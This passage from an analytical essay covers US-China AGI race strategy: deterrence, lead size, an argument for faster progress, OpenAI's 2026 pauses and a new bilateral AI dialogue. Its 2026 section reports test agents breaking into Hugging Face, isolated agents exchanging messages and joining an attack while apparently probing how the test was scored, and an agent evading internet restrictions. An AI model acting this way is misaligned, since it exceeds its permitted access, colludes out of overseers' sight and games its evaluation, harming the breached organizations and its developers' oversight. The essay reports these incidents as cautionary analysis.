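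Keeping a lead could also conflict with keeping the peace. A leader needs better security to stop rivals from stealing its models, but the same measures would block covert sabotage and cyberattacks, leaving a rival with only missiles. The rival might fire them at the wrong building, or at a data center that was doing nothing unusual.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum conclude that deterrence might delay progress but would not stop it permanently, and that nobody can yet tell whether it would make nuclear war more or less likely than a race would. American strategists are already considering intervention. CNAS recommends that the United States run an exercise to test when and how it might act to stop China from developing AGI, and that it prepare to reverse-engineer or steal the technology if China gets it first. Chinese planners will probably reason the same way.

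### Whether a large lead or faster progress would be safer

Aschenbrenner proposes guarding against loss of control with a lead large enough to allow a pause for safety work. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model partly supports him, because in it a leader whose advantage is larger than the level of enmity can be completely safe.

Whether a sprint produces such a lead depends on how the rival responds. The United States increases its lead if it sprints alone, but if China sprints too, the lead may stay the same while enmity rises, which is more dangerous than if neither had sprinted. A country can also increase its lead by slowing its rival down, but Chan's account of the chip controls suggests that this has drawbacks too.

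The leader would also have to be willing to use up its lead on safety work. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* doubts that the Trump administration would, because it has announced that it intends to dominate AI but has shown little concern about whether a superintelligence would have the right goals. Aschenbrenner also has to assume that China would not attack while the United States was ahead and had slowed down to work on safety.

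Sarah Kreps, a political scientist, defends speed for a different reason. In her chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues, she argues that faster progress towards AGI could make relations between the great powers more stable. It would shorten the dangerous period before AGI, when nobody knows who is ahead or what the technology can do, and so leave less time for a fatal mistake.

Suppose there is a 2 percent chance each year, while the uncertainty lasts, that a misjudgment leads to a major war. Over ten years the total risk is about 18 percent (1 − 0.98¹⁰). If faster progress cut the period to three years, the total would fall to about 6 percent. But if racing also raised the yearly risk, the benefit would shrink, and it would disappear once the yearly risk reached about 6.5 percent. Kreps could be right if a race no more than triples the yearly risk.

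The missile gap suggests that clarity helps, since American fears faded once satellites had photographed the Soviet launch sites. However, the news in 1961 reassured the side that had been afraid. If clarity instead showed that one country was about to gain a decisive advantage, the other would have its strongest reason yet to attack. Clarity also does not reduce the risk of losing control of AGI, which a faster race increases.

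### Pauses and talks in 2026

Events in 2026 gave some evidence on whether AI stays within its limits and whether competitors can slow down. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cyberattacks broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR's August investigation found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from each other, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seem mainly to have been trying to find out how the test was scored. Anthropic disclosed the same month that its models had breached three organizations during tests that staff had set up wrongly.

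None of these agents was trying to take over the world, and the companies brought the incidents under control. But as the theory predicts, the agents pursued a goal their developers had rewarded, using means the developers had not allowed. A much more capable system that behaved the same way would be harder to stop.

OpenAI responded by slowing down. According to its *Path to Astra* (September 2026), it paused some training of its latest models for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until late August. After another agent got around restrictions on its internet access in September, the company stopped work on its most capable models until it had better safeguards. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026) says OpenAI also dropped plans to release a model in October because the model did not reliably stay within the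 limits it was given.

These pauses count against the claim that competition makes restraint impossible. They also used up little of the lead over China. Even if all of OpenAI's progress had stopped for the first two weeks, OpenAI would have lost only about a ninth of a four-month lead. However, it paused only after its agents had caused trouble, and a pause during an intelligence explosion would sacrifice far more progress.

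In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei proposed three steps: outside evaluators working inside the companies, coordination within the industry on how fast to go, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the first without waiting for others, and Altman promised that OpenAI would match it. The second and third are harder because they depend on competitors.

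President Trump has dismissed warnings about AI safety, but his government has begun to talk to China. CNAS reports that the two presidents discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and told their officials to set up a channel for further talks. Before that visit, Xiao Qian had called safety one of the few areas where meaningful cooperation was still possible, in *AI Safety Is Where U.S.-China Cooperation Still Matters*, written at Tsinghua University. Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (September 2026) reports that after a second summit, Washington announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a regular dialogue, with the next exchange due by November. Washington called it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", while a Chinese statement called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

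A limit on AGI would require much more than dialogue. Each side would need to verify that the other was complying, preferably without learning its secrets. Katzke and Futerman are optimistic about this because they think a superintelligence project would be easy to tell apart from civilian AI. That seems doubtful while companies develop their most advanced systems in the same data centers that serve ordinary customers. Telling them apart also gets harder as better algorithms reduce the computing power a project needs.

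Some useful steps do not require much trust. During the Cold War, the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about locks that prevent unauthorized use of nuclear weapons, because an accidental Soviet launch would have been a disaster for Americans too. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* suggests also sharing methods for controlling AI, since no country benefits if its rival loses control of its AI. The incident channel could also help. If an American company's agents escaped from a test and broke into a Chinese government network, Beijing might take it for a deliberate attack, and Washington would need a quick, believable way to explain that it wasn't.
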